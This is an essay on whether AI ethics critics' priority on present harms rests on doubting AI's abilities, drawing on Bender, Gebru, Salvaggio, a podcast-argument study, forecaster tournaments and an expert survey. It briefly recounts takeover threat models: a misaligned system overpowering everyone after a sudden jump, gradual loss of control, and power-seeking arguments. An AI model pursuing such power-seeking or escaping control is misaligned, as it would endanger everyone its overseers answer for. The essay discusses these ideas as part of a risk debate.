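In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna give reasons that rest on doubting what AI can do alongside reasons that don't. A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon quotes their claim that what companies now sell as AI "does not work, nor is it helpful" for most people alive. The book also describes British translators and illustrators who have lost work to AI, film studios that use image generators instead of concept artists, and a magazine that had to stop accepting stories because it was flooded with ones written by ChatGPT. The essay calls these positions contradictory, since nobody would want output that was truly garbage.

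The contradiction is easy to avoid. A publisher may replace a good translator with a bad program because the program costs almost nothing. The publisher gets the savings it wanted, but the translator loses her income and readers get a worse book. The translator would lose at least as much if the program were excellent, so the claim that AI does not work is unnecessary as a reason to care about her. The claim matters much more to the book's attack on people who fear a catastrophe.

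Bender had not given up that claim by 2026. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she describes the exploitation of the workers who prepare AI's training data. She also argues that companies infer their models' abilities from scores on a limited set of tests. Without a theory of how a system does better than chance, she writes, such claims "remain unsupported". That objection has less force when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, because nobody then needs a theory of how the model found it. In May, she and Hanna mocked a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on AI's existential threat. The description of their podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), calls the panel part of his "descent into doomerism".

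*Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, August 2026) says that its critique concerns problems in the systems, the companies behind them and the governments under those companies' influence. It tells journalists to ask whether a result is valuable enough to outweigh the ethical problems of using AI, a question that makes sense only if AI might deliver the result. It then tells them to ask what evidence there is that the tools work as advertised. Bender has always both objected to AI on ethical grounds and doubted what it can do, so nobody can observe what she would do if she held only one of these views.

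Timnit Gebru's recent statements also combine objections that depend on AI's limitations with objections that don't. In an interview, *Frugal AI*, Gebru (2026) says that doctors have used OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper to transcribe notes about patients, and that it sometimes invents whole sentences. She argues that one giant model for every purpose will never be safe, because nobody can define its task. A sufficiently reliable model would resolve much of that complaint, but not the one raised by her example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that refused to license its language recordings to an American company. As she tells it, the organisation objected that outsiders had beaten the language out of its speakers' grandparents and now wanted to sell it back to them. In November she appeared on a podcast, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, whose host,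 Duran (2026), asked whether talk of superintelligence was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources. His summary of the interview covers both the environmental damage of data centres and her account of what language models really are.

Salvaggio tried to separate reasons that rest on doubting what AI can do from reasons that don't. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), published in February and partly a reply to Kagan-Kans, opens with the sentence "AI technology is advancing". Salvaggio accepted that AI agents could write working code, and argued that this made several older problems worse. For example, if a town lets agents write the software that decides who gets benefits, errors can build up unnoticed until a retiree wrongly loses her income. He later wrote that expert criticism of language models was "never dependent on them being useless".

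Bender did not welcome this defence. She told Salvaggio that she had at first stopped reading after the opening sentence, and asked how he was measuring progress. She also thought he was implying that models could do something she and her co-authors had said they could not. Salvaggio replied that models can produce text, images or code that sometimes gives people what they ask for. He had meant to show that her work remained relevant, but wondered afterwards whether he had misunderstood her position. His own criticism clearly does not depend on AI being useless, but he could not show that this was also true of hers.

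Other critics deny that they must either call AI useless or drop their objections. Ray and Guest (2026) argue in *Contra Literacy-Laundering* that the issue is not whether language models work but "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They are especially concerned that AI displaces work that women have usually done. They still hold that pattern-matching is no substitute for thinking, but a secretary who loses her job to a program has the same complaint whether or not it thinks.

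Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the 2021 paper, seems to have changed her emphasis. A 2023 profile, TIME's *Margaret Mitchell*, placed her in a camp that considered AI less powerful than many people claimed. In February 2026, she spoke to reporters in Cairo about bias, privacy and the loss of human skills. Moho Amer (2026), in *Researcher Margaret Mitchell on Power, Privacy, Open AI*, reports her advice that society should always keep some experts who work without AI. The worry about losing skills grows as AI improves, because people have more reason to rely on it. She also wrote a 2026 essay titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", though Cybernetic Forests warns that there is more to it than its headline. The change is suggestive, but leaving her doubts out of one interview does not necessarily mean she has given them up.

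Most of these critics concede no more than that AI is useful. Salvaggio, for instance, puts present harms first while granting that AI is useful, but he still denies that language models are thinking machines. He does not say what he would put first if one of them could take control of a country, which is the question that matters here.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch comes closer to passing the harder test. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making superintelligence the sole focus, because "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". On this view, more capable AI is a reason for the group to do more of its present work.

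Ethan Mollick also comes close to putting present harms first without doubting what AI can do. He told Mills that AI had found errors in his new book and even in the sources he cited, and he agreed that people should worry about the apocalypse. But he complained that "1,000 other things" were "already going to happen", including changes to people's jobs that governments could still influence. His argument is mainly that these things are more certain, which doesn't depend on AI being weak. Still, overthrowing a government is far harder than checking a book's sources, and he may doubt that AI could do it. He also gave no estimate of the risk, and he might rank the problems differently if he thought the chance of extinction was 10%.

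### Evidence from podcasts, forecasters and a survey

Finding out how common each kind of reason is requires looking across many people's arguments. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse what guests said about AI's risks in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. They divided each argument into premises of five types: definitions, facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for *root* disagreements, which did not depend on any other disagreement between the two.

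About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk were over claims about cause and effect (40.1%) or forecasts (25.7%). Another 19% were over facts about the present, and only 11.1% were over value judgements. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable.

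This result fits the suspicion that people who dismiss catastrophe mostly do so because of what they expect AI to do. However, Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, not people who put present harms first with people who put catastrophe first. An advocate for tenants could be an optimist about existential risk, a pessimist, or neither. Differences in values can also explain little of the disagreement over whether AI might kill everyone, because hardly anyone wants that, but they can explain more of the disagreement over whom to help first.

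The podcast comparison between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio comes nearer to that question. They agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements are about values. One is whether governments should act urgently to protect those who lose out even if most people gain, a dispute familiar to prioritarians. This comparison was not typical, since value judgements made up only 6.7% of root disagreements about jobs overall. They were much more prominent in arguments about AI companions, where people also disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

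The method also has limits. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. That is reassuring about what the guests said, but the check didn't test what moved them. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about that, and note that what people say may not match their private reasoning.

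They cite an earlier project that gave unstated values more chance to emerge. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people worried about existential risk from AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. They spent about two months reading and debating each other's arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute reported that the participants barely changed their views. By the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%.

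The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The typical sceptic saw about a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other terrible outcome within the next thousand years, compared with about 40% for the worried group. So the sceptics thought AI could be dangerous, but they expected the danger to come later. However, the institute had chosen them for their low estimates of the risk, not because they wanted money to go to victims of biased software.

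Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument about power-seeking that Thorstad criticises, and the least concerned experts knew least about such ideas. Knowing the arguments might have made some of them more worried, but people also read less about dangers they already find implausible, so the survey cannot show which came first. Of all those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many people who work on other problems may therefore take the danger seriously.

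### Why people's reasons line up

If people judged each question separately, we would expect more mixed views than the public dispute contains. Four such questions are whether AI will soon be very capable, whether its present harms are severe, whether safety research works and whether the public wants more of it. If half of all people answered yes to each, and the answers were independent, only one person in eight would give the four answers that best suit one side or the other.

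The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term *belief system overkill* for the tendency to find that every consideration supports one's own side. His example in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) was the debate about banning nuclear tests. Supporters of a ban tended to believe that tests seriously endangered health, would not improve weapons much and increased international tension. Opponents tended to reject all three claims. Yet whether fallout harms health has nothing to do with whether a test improves a warhead, so a person could easily have accepted one claim and rejected another.

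*What Dilemma?* (2013), by Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto, describes a possible cause. The more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. In one experiment, reading essays about whether capital punishment was inherently right or wrong changed what participants believed about its harms and benefits, even though the essays contained no information about its effects. People seem to be uncomfortable with the idea that something wrong might work.

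Someone who thinks that AI companies stole artists' work and exploited poor people may find it similarly uncomfortable to admit that the companies' products are impressive. Her doubt about AI would then result from her moral view rather than be a reason for it. This complicates the test, because if she had to accept, after seeing a new model, that AI was dangerous, she might keep putting present harms first and decide that safety research was useless. She would pass the test only because she was willing to replace any belief that conflicted with that priority.

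Beliefs can also go together for good reasons, so the pattern alone does not prove that anyone is reasoning badly. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable should expect it to harm more patients, so the two opinions support each other. People also learn from those they trust, and a researcher who has watched a company exaggerate what its face-recognition software can do has some reason to distrust the same company's warnings about superintelligence.

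### The other side's change of argument

People who fear a catastrophe have changed their arguments too, as Tom Sittler described in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had focused on a sudden jump in ability, after which a system with the wrong goals could overpower everyone. By 2019 several prominent researchers no longer relied on a sudden jump. Some, including Paul Christiano, described how people might lose control gradually. Others worried more that people would misuse AI or that it would make war more likely. All of them still thought AI deserved a great deal of attention.

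A critic could likewise ask these researchers whether they would have put catastrophe first if they had never believed in a sudden jump. They may have had several reasons from the start, each sufficient on its own. Or they may have found better arguments later, as people in a young field often do. But by then some had built careers and friendships around the danger, which would have made it hard to conclude they had been wrong.

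Changes in someone's estimate can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and eight of those points come from a possible sudden jump. If she decides that a jump is half as likely as she thought, her estimate should fall to 6%, unless she has found other dangers that add four points. If her estimate stays at 10% each time her arguments change, she probably did not get it from the arguments.

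Belief system overkill can also affect people who fear extinction. They may be too ready to believe that biased software does little damage, that safety research works and that the public agrees with them. Yampolskiy at least doesn't assume that safety research works. He believes that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever, which would be a reason not to fund research on controlling it, but he can still consistently want to stop anyone from building one.

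### Why a reason's history does not settle its soundness

Suppose a man opposes a new factory because it would spoil his view. He then finds a report that its smoke would poison children at the school next door, and he talks about nothing else. His neighbours may be right that he never cared about the school, but they would be foolish to ignore the report, because his motives don't change how poisonous the smoke would be.

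Someone who began to talk about justice only after AI had become impressive may still have a good argument. The families whom the Dutch tax authority ruined have the same claim to compensation whoever takes up their cause. A company that warns of extinction to impress investors may also be right about the danger. People on both sides often point out that an opponent has changed her reasons, perhaps because that is much easier than answering the new ones.

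A reason's history matters more when nobody can check the reason itself. If an expert says the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%, most people have to decide how far to trust her. It then helps to know whether she has ever changed her estimate in response to evidence, and whether she wanted the answer she reached.

Whether these arguments were the real reasons also matters to anyone who needs allies. Ana, Beth and Clara might all sign a campaign's petition for a law on hiring software. If new evidence persuades them that the risk of catastrophe is 5%, Ana and Beth will want to spend their next donation on preventing it, and only Clara will still put the hiring law first.
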